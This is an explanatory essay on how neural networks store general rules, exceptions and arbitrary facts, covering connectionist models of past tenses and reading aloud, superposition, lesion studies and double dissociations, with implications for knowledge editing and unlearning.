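# Whether neural networks store memorized facts and general rules differently, and what follows for unlearning

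## Rules, exceptions and arbitrary facts in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples rather than following instructions a programmer wrote. It learns patterns that cover many cases, such as how to add two numbers or how English verbs form the past tense, as well as isolated facts, such as the name of a country's capital. Both are stored in the same set of numbers, the network's weights. Since the 1980s, psychologists have asked whether a network stores the two in different ways. This now matters in practice because AI developers would like to delete some knowledge from a trained network, such as knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, and leave the rest intact.

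### From rules to arbitrary facts

English speakers who meet the made-up verb "wug" can work out that its past tense is "wugged", but they can't work out "went" from "go" and have to come across it and remember it. A stranger's birthday is even more arbitrary, since memorizing ten thousand birthdays doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

Adding -ed to form the past tense is a regularity, a pattern that many cases share, so that learning some of them gives the right answer on new ones. "Rule" means the same thing here, and it need not mean that the network contains anything like a written instruction. A person's birthday is an arbitrary fact, an input-output pair (name in, date out) that nobody can work out from other pairs. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) formally defines arbitrary facts as those where the correct answer to each question is drawn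 at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and knowing other people's birthdays doesn't improve the odds of guessing it. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523, an example from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), is different because a system that has learned to compare numbers gets it right without having seen the pair.

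"Went" is an exception, a case that breaks a regularity. Most exceptions break it only in part. PINT does not rhyme with MINT, HINT and PRINT, but its consonants have their usual sounds. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, make the same point about verbs. The past tense of "make" is irregular, but it is "made" and not an unrelated form like "glorp". It keeps the opening consonant and vowel of "make" and ends in the same "d" sound as many regular past tenses. A quasi-regular domain is a body of knowledge with a main pattern and exceptions that depart from it to different degrees, as "kept", "ran" and "went" increasingly do.

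So the three opening cases are points on a scale, and one can put numbers on it. Wu, Cotterell and O'Donnell (2019), in *Morphological Irregularity Correlates with Frequency*, take a model of a language's word forms, remove one verb from its training in all its forms, and ask what probability $p$ the model gives to the correct form. The removal is needed because any adult speaker fully expects "went"; what makes it irregular is that the rest of English gives no reason to. Their degree of irregularity is

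$$\iota = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With natural logarithms, a form that can be predicted from the other verbs with 99% confidence scores about −4.6, and one with a 50% chance scores 0. The formula also works outside grammar. A birthday, at one chance in 365, scores about +5.9. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) apply a similar idea to images. They train many copies of a network on random subsets of the data, which vary in size. An image's score is how often the copies not trained on it label it correctly, averaged across subset sizes.

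A single score for unpredictability doesn't distinguish exceptions from arbitrary facts, though. "Went" and a birthday both score as unpredictable, but other verbs strongly suggest a specific wrong answer, "goed", which young children do produce, while other people's birthdays don't suggest any particular date. To store an exception, a network therefore has to override a pattern that it needs elsewhere. A purely arbitrary fact conflicts with no pattern, so the network only has to add it.

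### Units, weights and training

A network consists of many small processing units, often called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer below and multiplies each one by the weight, or strength, of the connection it came through. It then adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total, for example the total itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a network that processes images, the first layers may come to detect edges, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), although no one designs these detectors.

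They come from training, which usually starts from random weights. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a formula scores how wrong the output is. This score is the loss, $L$. Calculus then gives, for every weight $w$, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and the training program shifts each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

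$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then comes the next batch of examples, and so on, often for a very long time. This is gradient descent. Nothing in it reserves a weight for an item.

A language model is a network that does this with text. Kalai and Vempala note that it is formally a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the same model can predict the next word of an existing text or write a new text word by word. The model "knows" the capital of France if it gives "Paris" a high probability after the words "The capital of France is", and it has no entry for France to look up. Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw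 on other tokens when processing each one. Developers first train them on an enormous body of text (pre-training) and then on smaller, chosen data (fine-tuning).

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, find it perhaps surprising that transformers learn both rules and facts within a single architecture, since accounts of the brain often assign reasoning and memory to separate regions. Psychologists and linguists long disputed whether regular past tenses such as "wugged" and irregular ones such as "went" need separate mechanisms. Training gives one reason to expect some difference even in a single network. Thousands of verbs push the weights in the same direction, towards -ed, while a person's birthday affects them only when that person comes up in the data. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization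 in deep learning* describes this as shared structure getting more frequent and more consistent updates than one-off facts. This argument is about learning and doesn't establish how the network stores rules and facts.

### Why one weight serves many items

A network can learn a new item without wiping out the old ones, even though each example shifts a large share of the weights. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), an early and influential account of such networks, explains why. The network changes a great many weights very slightly. For the item it is learning, these changes all push in the same direction and add up. For an unrelated item, some help and some hinder, so they mostly cancel.

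The effects of weight changes do not cancel out for related items. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also shift its output about gorillas, because the two apes activate similar patterns of units. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further weight changes will link the liking for onions only to the features that set chimpanzees apart. The spillover to gorillas counts as generalization if the resulting answer is right and as interference if it is wrong.

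The other reason features share units is that a language model has to respond to far more features of text than it has units. When features outnumber units, they cannot each have their own, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a single unit may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. This works as long as few of the features occur at once, because most potential collisions then never happen. Such sharing is usually called superposition, and much of the current work on it goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

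It may seem that arbitrary facts, at least, would need units of their own, since sharing makes similar inputs have similar effects. Hinton and colleagues took up exactly this case, using the link between a word's spelling and its meaning. (The link is nearly arbitrary, though not quite: "sneer", "snarl" and "snigger" all have to do with the nose or mouth.) In one of their two designs each word has its own unit. In the other, each unit responds to a whole set of words, say every three-letter word that begins with "c", and sends a signal to every feature of meaning that any word in the set has. A feature switches on only if all the active units support it. The features of "cat" always pass that test when the word is "cat". A wrong feature passes only if every active set happens to contain some other word that has it, and the chance of this is

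$$f = \left(1-(1-p)^{\,w-1}\right)^{u},$$

where $p$ is the share of words that have the feature, $w$ the number of words in each set and $u$ the number of units active for each word. If one word in a hundred has the feature, each set holds twenty words and ten units are active, $f$ is about 2.5 in a hundred million. This network needs only half as many of these units as there are words, and each unit serves twenty of them. Arbitrary pairs can therefore share units after all. Whether a trained network makes them do so is a separate matter.

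Combinations of features can share units in two ways, which Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates with coloured shapes. Suppose four colours and four shapes make sixteen combinations. A code with one unit for each combination takes sixteen units. A code with one unit for each colour and each shape takes eight, and a green square shares the "green" unit with a green circle. A third code numbers the combinations from 0 to 15 and writes each number in binary across four units. Each of these units also serves many combinations, but they share a binary digit rather than a colour or shape. The four-unit code saves space but has little other benefit, whereas the eight-unit code lets a network treat all green things alike, as a rule requires.

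### Four things that "stored differently" can mean

Researchers call an item localized if few units or weights carry it and they carry little else, and distributed if many carry it and also serve other items. Each definition combines properties that can occur separately. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* recounts that the philosopher Tim van Gelder found researchers using "distributed" in several senses, including being spread over many units and using the same units as other items. The claim that a network stores rules and arbitrary facts differently could mean any of the following.

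- They are in different places, for instance in different layers.
- Arbitrary facts share less with one another, or with everything else, than the cases of a rule do.
- An arbitrary fact takes up fewer units, or fewer directions in weight space. A direction is a pattern of joint change across many weights, such as "raise these two and lower those two by the same amount".
- Small changes to the weights break arbitrary facts more easily.

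Two items can be stored in the same place, share all their weights and take up the same number of units, yet one can be more fragile than the other. A network with four weights is enough to show this. It has four input units and one output unit, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "yes" and a negative one "no". Item A sets the inputs to (1, 1, 1, 1), item B sets them to (1, −1, 1, −1), and the right answer is "yes" for both. With weights (3, 2, 3, 2), the total is 10 for A and 2 for B, so the network gets both right. Lowering the first and third weights by 1.5 each reduces A's total to 7, which still gives "yes", but reduces B's to −1, which gives "no".

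Ablation means removing or zeroing part of a network to see what it can no longer do (older papers call this a lesion). Suppose an experimenter zeroes the first weight. B fails and A survives, although both use that weight equally. A survives because its total is larger, so the result doesn't show that the network stores B in the first weight. Zeroing the second weight would even raise B's total, from 2 to 4. The change that removes B alone is a direction involving all four weights. Subtracting 0.5 from the first and third weights and adding 0.5 to the other two makes all four 2.5, which brings B's total to exactly 0 and leaves A's at exactly 10.

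Other combinations are easy to construct. A network could process verbs in one block of units and birthdays in another, with every unit in a block used for every item there. The locations would differ, but the degree of sharing within each block would be the same. An item could also depend on a single unit that fifty other items depend on too. Or it could be spread across a hundred units that no other item uses, and it would then probably survive the loss of any one of them.

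### Editing, unlearning and relearning

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained model outputs about a chosen fact while leaving its other outputs unchanged, for example after a country gets a new president. Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge or a chosen ability from a trained model. The forget set contains the examples the model should lose, and the retain set contains those it should keep. The two tasks overlap, and *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) studies editing as a way to unlearn. Relearning is further training that brings the removed knowledge back, intentionally or not.

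If an arbitrary fact has a few weights or a direction largely to itself, an editor can change it and disturb little else. If it shares weights with unrelated facts, removing it may damage them, and retraining the model on some of the removed facts may bring back others. Fragile facts should be easy to remove, but fragility is weak evidence of whether they will stay removed. Deleting one case of a rule achieves nothing while the other cases still imply it. For example, a model that has lost "jumped" but kept the -ed rule can produce "jumped" again. Hazardous knowledge, the kind that would help someone cause mass harm, is plausibly a mixture of arbitrary facts and general rules. The name of a particular strain is close to arbitrary, but much of what makes a procedure work follows from ordinary biology and chemistry, which developers want their models to keep.

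## How one network learns both a rule and its exceptions

In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to produce the sound of an English verb's past tense from the sound of its present tense. The network used the same procedure for regular verbs like "bake", irregular verbs like "take" and verbs that weren't in its training data. This work set off a long dispute over whether regular and irregular forms need separate mechanisms. The dispute soon spread to reading aloud, where researchers ran the most direct tests.

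### The case for two mechanisms

One argument holds that people form the past tense with a rule and a separate store of exceptions, because neither a rule nor memory alone could produce every form they use. Either could produce "baked", but only a rule that adds -ed could produce "daked" from the made-up verb "dake", and only memory could produce "took". People can produce all three. In the version of this argument that Steven Pinker and Alan Prince defended in 1988, the store of exceptions is an associative network rather than a list. Both sides of the debate therefore accepted that something like a network could hold "took", but they disagreed about whether the same network also produces "baked".

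Seidenberg and Plaut, who took the one-network side, list the main evidence against their view. People produce common irregular past tenses more easily than rare ones, but how common a regular verb is makes little or no difference, as one would expect if a rule ignores the individual word. People also have no trouble forming the past tense of verbs that sound like nothing else in English, such as "ploamph". Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network generalized by similarity of sound and sometimes produced badly wrong forms, such as "toureder" for the past tense of "tour". Children memorize a few past tenses correctly and later start saying "runned". The network went through a similar phase only because Rumelhart and McClelland changed its training data partway through, in a way that doesn't match what children hear.

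Max Coltheart and others proposed a dual-route model of reading aloud. One route applies rules that link graphemes (letters or letter groups that stand for one sound, such as TH) to phonemes (speech sounds). The other looks up whole words. The model must use the rules to read a nonword like MAVE and the lookup to read an exception like PINT correctly. Some people with brain injuries lose much more of one of these abilities than of the other.

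In *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, Seidenberg and McClelland (1989) replaced both routes with a single network. It had 400 units for spelling, 460 for sound and 200 hidden units between the two. It contained no entries for words and no pronunciation rules. After training on 2,897 one-syllable words, it pronounced all but 77 of them correctly, and most of the 77 were rare words with irregular pronunciations.

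### The trouble with nonwords

Derek Besner and colleagues then tested the 1989 network on made-up words. It got 51% right on one list, compared with 89% for people. The scoring was somewhat stricter for the network, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. This was the critics' best point, because a network that handles the words it was trained on but fails on new ones looks like a lookup table. Dual-route theorists had always said that no single system could read both exceptions and made-up words well.

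Seidenberg and McClelland answered that their network had been trained on only about 3,000 words, while a skilled reader knows perhaps ten times as many. Coltheart's group replied that their own program, which learned explicit rules from the same 3,000 words, did much better. Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) argue in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* that this comparison is unfair, because the program's designers had given it a good deal of knowledge about how letters and sounds can relate. That objection is fair, but if 3,000 words are enough for a learner that starts with the right assumptions, then the 1989 network's poor performance was partly due to the assumptions it started with.

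Plaut and colleagues thought so too, and they blamed the network's input code, which made regular pronunciations look irregular. The 1989 units responded to groups of three adjacent letters, counting the edge of a word as a letter. LOG contains LO, LOG and OG (the first and last with an edge), GLAD contains GL, GLA, LAD and AD, and SPLIT contains SP, SPL, PLI, LIT and IT. The letter L stands for the same sound in all three words, but they have no group in common, so the network had to learn that sound separately for each word.

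### The 1996 network step by step

The new code splits a one-syllable word into the consonants before the vowel, the vowel, and the consonants after it. It has one input unit for each grapheme in each part, 105 in all. MINT switches on M in the first part, I in the second, and N and T in the third. Where a group of letters could be one grapheme or several, the code switches on all the possibilities, so SCHOOL switches on S, C, H and CH. The units don't record the order of the consonants, because English almost always fixes it. For example, a syllable that starts with the sounds "s", "t" and "r" can only start with "str". Three extra units handle pairs that can occur in either order, as in CLASP and LAPSE. The 61 output units code phonemes in the same three parts.

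The network has 100 hidden units between the two layers. Each receives a connection from every grapheme unit and sends one to every phoneme unit. A unit with total weighted input $x$ outputs $1/(1+e^{-x})$, a number between 0 and 1. The pronunciation consists of the phonemes whose units output more than 0.5, read from left to right. It always includes the most active vowel, even if its output is 0.5 or lower, because every syllable has a vowel.

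The training words numbered 2,998. For each of them the program compared every phoneme unit's output $s$ with its correct value $c$, which is 1 or 0, and computed the loss

$$C = -\sum_i \left[\,c_i \log_2 s_i + (1-c_i)\log_2(1-s_i)\,\right].$$

A unit that should be on adds 1 to the loss if its output is 0.5 and about 6.6 if its output is 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized more heavily. The program then adjusted the weights by gradient descent, using back-propagation, which works backwards from the output to find each weight's effect on the loss. Common words counted for more than rare ones. Weight decay also pulled every weight slightly towards zero, which keeps weights from growing larger than the task requires.

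After 300 passes through the list, the network correctly pronounced all 2,972 words that have a single pronunciation. For the other 13 spellings, such as LEAD, it gave one of the two correct pronunciations. So it had learned all the exceptions, but its performance on nonwords mattered more.

*Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords* (Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg, 1995) had already reported results from a nearly identical network. The table gives the percentage of nonwords that people and the three networks pronounced according to the standard rules. Robert Glushko made the first list from regular words (HEAN, from DEAN) and the second from exceptions (HEAF, from DEAF). The third list contains miscellaneous nonwords such as FRANE.

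| | From regular words | From exceptions | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| 1989 network | 60.5 | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| 1995 network | 94.2 | 69.8 | 88.8 |
| 1996 network | 97.7 | 72.1 | 85.0 |

People also depart from the rules in the middle column, and for the same reason as the new networks, so the networks' results there aren't necessarily a weakness. By the rules, GROOK should rhyme with SPOOK, but 11 of the 12 training words that end in OOK rhyme with TOOK, and the network pronounced GROOK that way too. All of the 1996 network's "irregular" answers on this list matched the pronunciation of some real word with the same ending.

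Some of the mistakes on the third list are more revealing. The network could not pronounce the second J in JINJE because no training word has a J after the vowel, so the weights from that unit had never been trained. A written rule that J makes the sound at the start of "jam" would have covered the case. This is the closest parallel in reading to "ploamph", and here the critics were right that a network of this kind extends a pattern only to inputs whose parts appeared in the relevant position during training. Plaut and colleagues call this a shortcoming that a complete account would have to address.

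The 1995 paper partly answers another objection, that the researchers did the hard part themselves when they designed the code. It describes a network whose input is plain letters in fixed positions. The network produces one phoneme at a time, and when it gets stuck, it shifts the word so that the difficult letters fall at the position where it has had the most training. It learned all but nine of the training words and gave the regular pronunciation for 88.8% of the miscellaneous nonwords. So the particular code isn't essential, although a network apparently does need some way to use the same weights for the same letter in different places.

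### Frequency, friends and enemies

Plaut and colleagues used a network simple enough to solve by hand to explain why PINT takes longer to learn than MINT. It has letter units, no hidden units, and one output unit that should be positive for the long vowel of PINE and negative for the short vowel of PIN. Each time a word comes up, the learning rule raises the weight from each of its letters by a small amount $\varepsilon$ if the vowel is long and lowers it by $\varepsilon$ if the vowel is short.

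After training, a letter's weight is $\varepsilon$ times the number of long-vowel presentations it has occurred in, minus the same for short vowels. To pronounce a word, the network adds up the weights of the word's letters. Each past presentation of any word therefore contributes $\varepsilon$ once for every letter the two words share, with a plus sign if their vowels agree and a minus sign if they don't. Researchers call similar words that agree friends and similar words that disagree enemies. For a test word $t$ the output, counted as positive when it is correct, is

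$$s_t = \sigma\!\left(\varepsilon\Big[F_t\,O_{tt} + \sum_{\text{friends } f} F_f\,O_{ft} \;-\; \sum_{\text{enemies } e} F_e\,O_{et}\Big]\right).$$

$F$ is the number of times the network has trained on a word, $O$ is the number of letters two words have in common (so $O_{tt}$ is the test word's own length), and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Plaut and colleagues call this the frequency-consistency equation.

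Their example has ten words. DINT, HINT, LINT, MINT and TINT have the short vowel, and PINT, FINE, LINE, MINE and PINE have the long one. Each word comes up five times, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. PINT shares nine letters with its friends (the other words with its vowel), three with PINE and two each with FINE, LINE and MINE. It shares fifteen with its enemies (the words with the other vowel), since all five contain I, N and T. MINT shares twelve letters with its friends, three with each of the four. It also shares twelve with its enemies, three each with PINT and MINE and two each with FINE, LINE and PINE.

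| | Own training | Friends | Enemies | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINT | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 5 × 15 = 75 | 0.1 × (−10) = −1 |
| MINT | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 5 × 12 = 60 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |

The network gets MINT right and makes PINT rhyme with it. Extra practice on PINT would fix the error. If PINT came up eight times and the other words still came up five times each, PINT's total would be 0.1 × (32 + 45 − 75) = 0.2, which is just enough. But PINT is an enemy of MINT and the two words use the same weights, so the three extra presentations would also lower MINT's total from 2 to 1.1.

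Changing the weights in proportion to the remaining error, as gradient descent does, reduces the damage. Words the network already gets right soon have little effect on the weights, while PINT continues to change them. After 20 passes, the network gets both PINT and MINT right, with totals of 0.86 and 1.70. Most of the correction went into the weight for the letter P, which rose from 1.00 to 2.37, because P distinguishes PINT from HINT, LINT and the rest.

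That trick works for ten words, but in a full vocabulary, a P that always favoured the long vowel would make the network mispronounce PIN and PIT. The network needs hidden units, which can respond to P *together with* INT. They learn such combinations slowly because similar inputs tend to produce similar responses in them too. A hidden unit that has come to respond to PINT will also respond a little to MINT. With hidden units the equation is only approximate, but the competition between friends and enemies remains.

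The equation can also be used to answer the argument from word frequency. Suppose extra practice adds 1 to a word's total input. The output for an exception with an input of 0 rises from 0 to 0.46, while the output for a regular word whose friends have already raised its input to 3 rises only from 0.91 to 0.96. Frequency should therefore matter a lot for exceptions and hardly at all for regular words, even though one procedure produces both. People's response times show this pattern when they read words aloud. If the pattern also holds for verbs, the lack of a frequency effect for regular verbs isn't evidence of a separate rule.

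The first 1996 network had more trouble with exceptions than with regular words even when the words were common, whereas people show little or no difference for common words. Plaut and colleagues suspected that they had given frequency too little weight by using the logarithm of each word's count, which shrank a range of about 70,000 to 1 to about 16 to 1. When they trained the network again with the real counts, the difference between exceptions and regular words was no longer statistically significant for common words but remained for rare ones. The network read nonwords about as well as before.

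Coltheart and Kathleen Rastle raised a different objection. In their data, people are slower to read exceptions whose irregular part comes early, so CHEF is harder than TOMB, and TOMB is harder than GLOW. This makes sense if people apply rules from left to right, but not if they process all the letters at once. Plaut and colleagues replied by counting similarly spelled words. Of 72 one-syllable words that begin with CH, 63 start with the sound in CHAIR and only five with the sound in CHEF, while 17 of the 29 words that end in OW rhyme with GLOW, so GLOW is hardly an exception. These three words therefore can't settle whether people read letters in sequence or all at once, but position may still have an effect among words matched for how many similarly spelled words share their pronunciation and how many don't.

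Friends and enemies don't fully explain the networks' behavior either. A later version settles on its answer gradually, so the time it takes can be measured. Frequency, consistency and two measures of word length together accounted for only 16% of the variation in this time across words, and consistency was the most important of the four.

### Removing hidden units one at a time

The one defense left to a dual-route theorist was that training might have divided the network's hidden units into some for the rules and others for the exceptions. The network would then be a dual-route model, even though nobody had designed it as one.

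In the 1995 paper, the researchers tested whether the network had divided itself into units for rules and units for exceptions. They removed each of the 100 hidden units in turn and checked the network on 48 exception words and 48 nonwords with matching endings. Performance on the nonwords measures how well the network applies the rules, since it can't have memorized them. A unit counted as contributing to an item if removing it raised the error on that item by at least 0.025. The number of exception words a unit contributed to correlated positively, at 0.40, with the number of nonwords it contributed to, whereas a divided network should have shown a negative correlation. Almost all units contributed substantially to both kinds of item.

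The 1996 paper repeated the test with other networks and stricter criteria. The correlation was 0.25 in the network described above and 0.71 in the one that settles gradually. None of the three results supports a division into two sets of units. But a correlation of 0.25 is weak. A unit's count for nonwords explains only about 6% of the variation in its count for exceptions, so many units could still contribute more to one than to the other. Some units also matter more than others for everything, which alone raises the correlation.

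Another limit of the test is that the error on PINT includes the error on its consonants, which are regular. A unit that only turned P into the right sound would count as contributing to an exception. The test therefore shows that exception words share units with nonwords, but it is weaker evidence about the exceptional vowel, which is the part the network can't get from the rule.

Plaut and colleagues looked at the vowel separately, in the network that settles gradually. They turned down the input from one part of a word's spelling until some part of the pronunciation failed. In regular words, each part of the pronunciation depended almost entirely on its own letters, although the vowel depended slightly on the consonants after it. The network can therefore read nonwords by combining the start of one word with the end of another. In exceptions, the consonants behaved in much the same way,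 but the vowel depended more on the surrounding consonants than on the vowel letter itself. PINT is, in their phrase, "three-quarters regular", and the network processes it that way rather than storing the word as a whole.

In the hidden layer, regular words and exceptions differ only slightly. The researchers correlated the effect a group of letters has on the hidden units by itself with its effect inside a word. The correlation would be 1 if the rest of the word made no difference. It averaged 0.83 for regular words and 0.80 for exceptions. The gap is statistically reliable, but the two ranges overlap considerably, so this measure alone is often not enough to tell which kind of word the network is processing.

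Exceptions take more capacity to learn than regular words, even when both share the same units. When Plaut and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden units instead of 100, it read nonwords almost as well as the larger network but did worse on exceptions, especially rare ones. After 500 passes, it performed about as well as the larger network had after 150.

### A second pathway through meaning

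People reading aloud can also recognize a word and use its meaning to pronounce it. Plaut and colleagues had always assumed two pathways, one from spelling directly to sound and one from spelling through meaning to sound. Dual-route theorists propose two because they think exceptions and nonwords require different kinds of mechanism. Plaut and colleagues instead treat both pathways as ordinary networks that do different jobs, and their direct pathway can learn exceptions.

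The last simulation in the 1996 paper asks what happens to the direct pathway when it learns alongside the other one. The researchers didn't build the pathway through meaning. They imitated it by adding extra input to the phoneme units, positive for phonemes that belonged in the word and negative for the rest. This help grew stronger over the course of training, faster for common words than for rare ones, and nonwords received none of it. In the equation it is one more term inside $\sigma$:

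$$s_t = \sigma\!\left(S_t + \varepsilon\Big[F_t\,O_{tt} + \sum_{f} F_f\,O_{ft} - \sum_{e} F_e\,O_{et}\Big]\right).$$

In the ten-word example, PINT's total was −1. With $S_t = 1.5$ it becomes 0.5, and the network gets PINT right without having learned anything new about it. MINT's total rises from 2 to 3.5, although the network already got MINT right at 2. Without $S_t$, the network still gets MINT right but again pronounces PINT to rhyme with it.

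In the full simulation, the network with help pronounced every word on the test lists correctly by pass 200. The researchers kept training it to pass 2,000, a stand-in for decades of reading, and tested the direct pathway at various points with the help switched off. At first the direct pathway improved on everything. From about pass 400 it got worse at rare exceptions, and later at common ones. Nearly all of its new mistakes were regularizations, meaning that it pronounced the word according to the rules. It still read nonwords well (97.7% correct at pass 2,000), and its accuracy on regular words barely fell.

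The training procedure caused this decline. Weights grow in response to error, so as the extra input reduced the error, there was less to keep the direct pathway's weights large, and weight decay continued to shrink them. Exceptions failed first because they depend on a few large weights that override the many small ones behind the regular pronunciation. Common exceptions lasted longer because any error on a common word causes a large correction. A network trained with the same settings but without the extra input did not decline this way. By pass 500 it pronounced all but nine of the 2,998 words correctly, exceptions included.

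Separation arose, then, when there was another source of the right answer and a penalty for keeping what that source made unnecessary. Whether a word was regular or an exception affected only which words the direct pathway lost first. The simulation doesn't show that a pathway through meaning would come to specialize in exceptions, because the researchers supplied that pathway's help by hand, and supplied it for regular words as well. The timing of the separation also depends on how fast they made the help grow. And a few patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings still read rare exceptions well. Plaut and colleagues can explain this only by supposing that these patients relied less on meaning before the loss.

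Even at pass 2,000 the separation was only partial. The direct pathway could still pronounce some exceptions (mostly common ones) on its own, something a pathway containing only rules could not have done.

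## What damage to a network shows about where knowledge is stored

Psychologists drew conclusions about the mind from brain injuries long before anyone removed units from a network. If an injury destroys one ability and leaves another intact, the two may depend on different parts of the brain. One such case is weak evidence, because the lost ability may be the harder of the two. A second patient with the opposite pattern seems to rule that out. Psychologists call a pair of opposite cases a double dissociation, and many have taken it as a sign that the mind has a separate component for each ability. Some of the best-known pairs involve rules and exceptions.

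### Patients who lose the rule or the exceptions

People with surface dyslexia read made-up words well but pronounce irregular words by the rules, so that SEW becomes "sue". One patient, KT, read every regular and made-up word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. Phonological dyslexia shows the reverse pattern, and the patient WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes the two disorders as a classic double dissociation.

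In 1997 Michael Ullman and colleagues reported a similar pair of patients, tested on the past tense. Both had aphasia, a loss of language after brain injury. FCL, whose injury was towards the front of the left hemisphere, had non-fluent aphasia, in which speech is halting and lacks many grammatical endings. FCL gave the right past tense for 69% of irregular verbs, 20% of regular verbs and 5% of made-up ones. JLU, whose injury was further back, had fluent aphasia and got 63% of irregular verbs and 90% of regular verbs right.

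FCL may be an unusual case. *Modeling the regular/irregular dissociation in non-fluent aphasia in a recurrent neural network* (Krauska and Feldman, 2022) cites a review by Yasmeen Faroqi-Shah of 66 people with non-fluent aphasia across seven languages. Many German and Dutch speakers did well on regular verbs and had varying trouble with irregular ones, and some English speakers also did better on regular verbs. If this kind of aphasia destroyed a rule, nearly all 66 people should have done much worse on regular verbs.

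The verbs in the test are also a problem. Adding -ed often puts several consonants together at the end of a word, which is hard for someone who has trouble producing sounds. In Ullman's test, the regular past tenses ended in 2.0 consonants on average and the irregular ones in 1.2. McClelland and Patterson (2002), in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, describe a study of ten non-fluent patients who had all done better on irregular verbs in a first test. In one task they got 37% of irregular and 20% of regular verbs right. When the verbs were matched for complexity of sound, they got 26% of irregular and 29% of regular verbs right. Sound may not be the whole explanation, because *The processing of English regular inflections* reports that endings such as "t" and "d" slow people down only when they fit the pattern of a grammatical ending.

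### One network with separate parts for sound and meaning

Joanisse and Seidenberg (1999), in *Impairments in verb morphology after brain injury*, showed that opposite deficits don't require separate machinery for regular and irregular verbs. Their network had units for the sound of a verb as heard, units for its sound as spoken, and a group of meaning units between them, with one unit for each verb and one for "past tense". They trained this same network on all the verbs, teaching it to understand a verb, to repeat it, to say it from its meaning, and to produce its past tense when the past-tense unit was on.

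Damage to the units for meaning mainly hurt irregular verbs, while damage to the units for sound mainly hurt made-up ones. "Take" sounds almost the same as "bake", so its meaning helps the network avoid adding the regular ending. A made-up verb has no meaning unit, so the network can use only its sound. The simulation therefore fits FCL's 5% on made-up verbs better than the 20% on real regular verbs, which also needs the argument about consonants to explain it. Joanisse and Seidenberg had to add random noise to the meaning units to get the contrast, so the two kinds of damage weren't strictly alike.

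Location did matter in this network, but the two locations held sound and meaning rather than rules and exceptions. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, had made a similar point about two other patients. One read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, and the other read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Plaut's network learned to go from the spelling of 40 words to their meaning and from there to their sound. A set of "clean-up" units pushed a rough pattern of meaning towards the nearest one the network had learned. Concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on these units, while abstract words relied more on the connections from the spelling. Every word used both, but cutting the connections from the spelling mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, and cutting the connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading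 of concrete words. Bullinaria thinks the only remaining dispute here is whether to call the two sets of connections "modules".

One half of a double dissociation can even arise without damage. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained a network with a single hidden layer until it got all its regular and irregular verbs right. A network with 80% of its connections removed before training learned 75% of the regular verbs and 22% of the irregular ones. Another network kept all its connections, but the regular ending was blanked out in 60% of cases in its training data, to imitate a child who often fails to hear it. It learned 38% of the regular verbs and 97% of the irregular ones.

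### Why weakly supported items fail first

Damage can make a network lose its exceptions but keep its rules even if the network has no specialized parts. Similar words can push a word's total input toward the correct answer ("friends") or away from it ("enemies"). The competition between them usually leaves a regular word's input far on the correct side of the line between right and wrong answers, and an exception's input closer to that line.

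In a large network, each hidden unit contributes only a little to any total. Removing a random share of the connections then shrinks every total by roughly the same proportion. If $S$ is an item's total before the damage, $\alpha$ the share of connections left and $\theta$ the smallest total that counts as correct, the item survives as long as

$$\alpha S \ge \theta, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \alpha \ge \frac{\theta}{S}.$$

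Bullinaria sets $\theta$ at 2.2, which corresponds to an output of about 0.9. A regular word with a total of 8.8 survives until three quarters of the connections are gone, but an exception with a total of 4.4 fails once half are gone. An experimenter who removed 60% of the connections would find the rule intact and the exception lost, even though the damage was the same everywhere.

Bullinaria tested this by training a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones with random answers. Half of each kind appeared 20 times as often as the other half. The items the network learned first ended up with the largest totals and were mostly the last to fail when Bullinaria removed connections. Regular items outlasted irregular ones of equal frequency, but common irregular items outlasted rare regular ones, so fragility doesn't depend on regularity alone.

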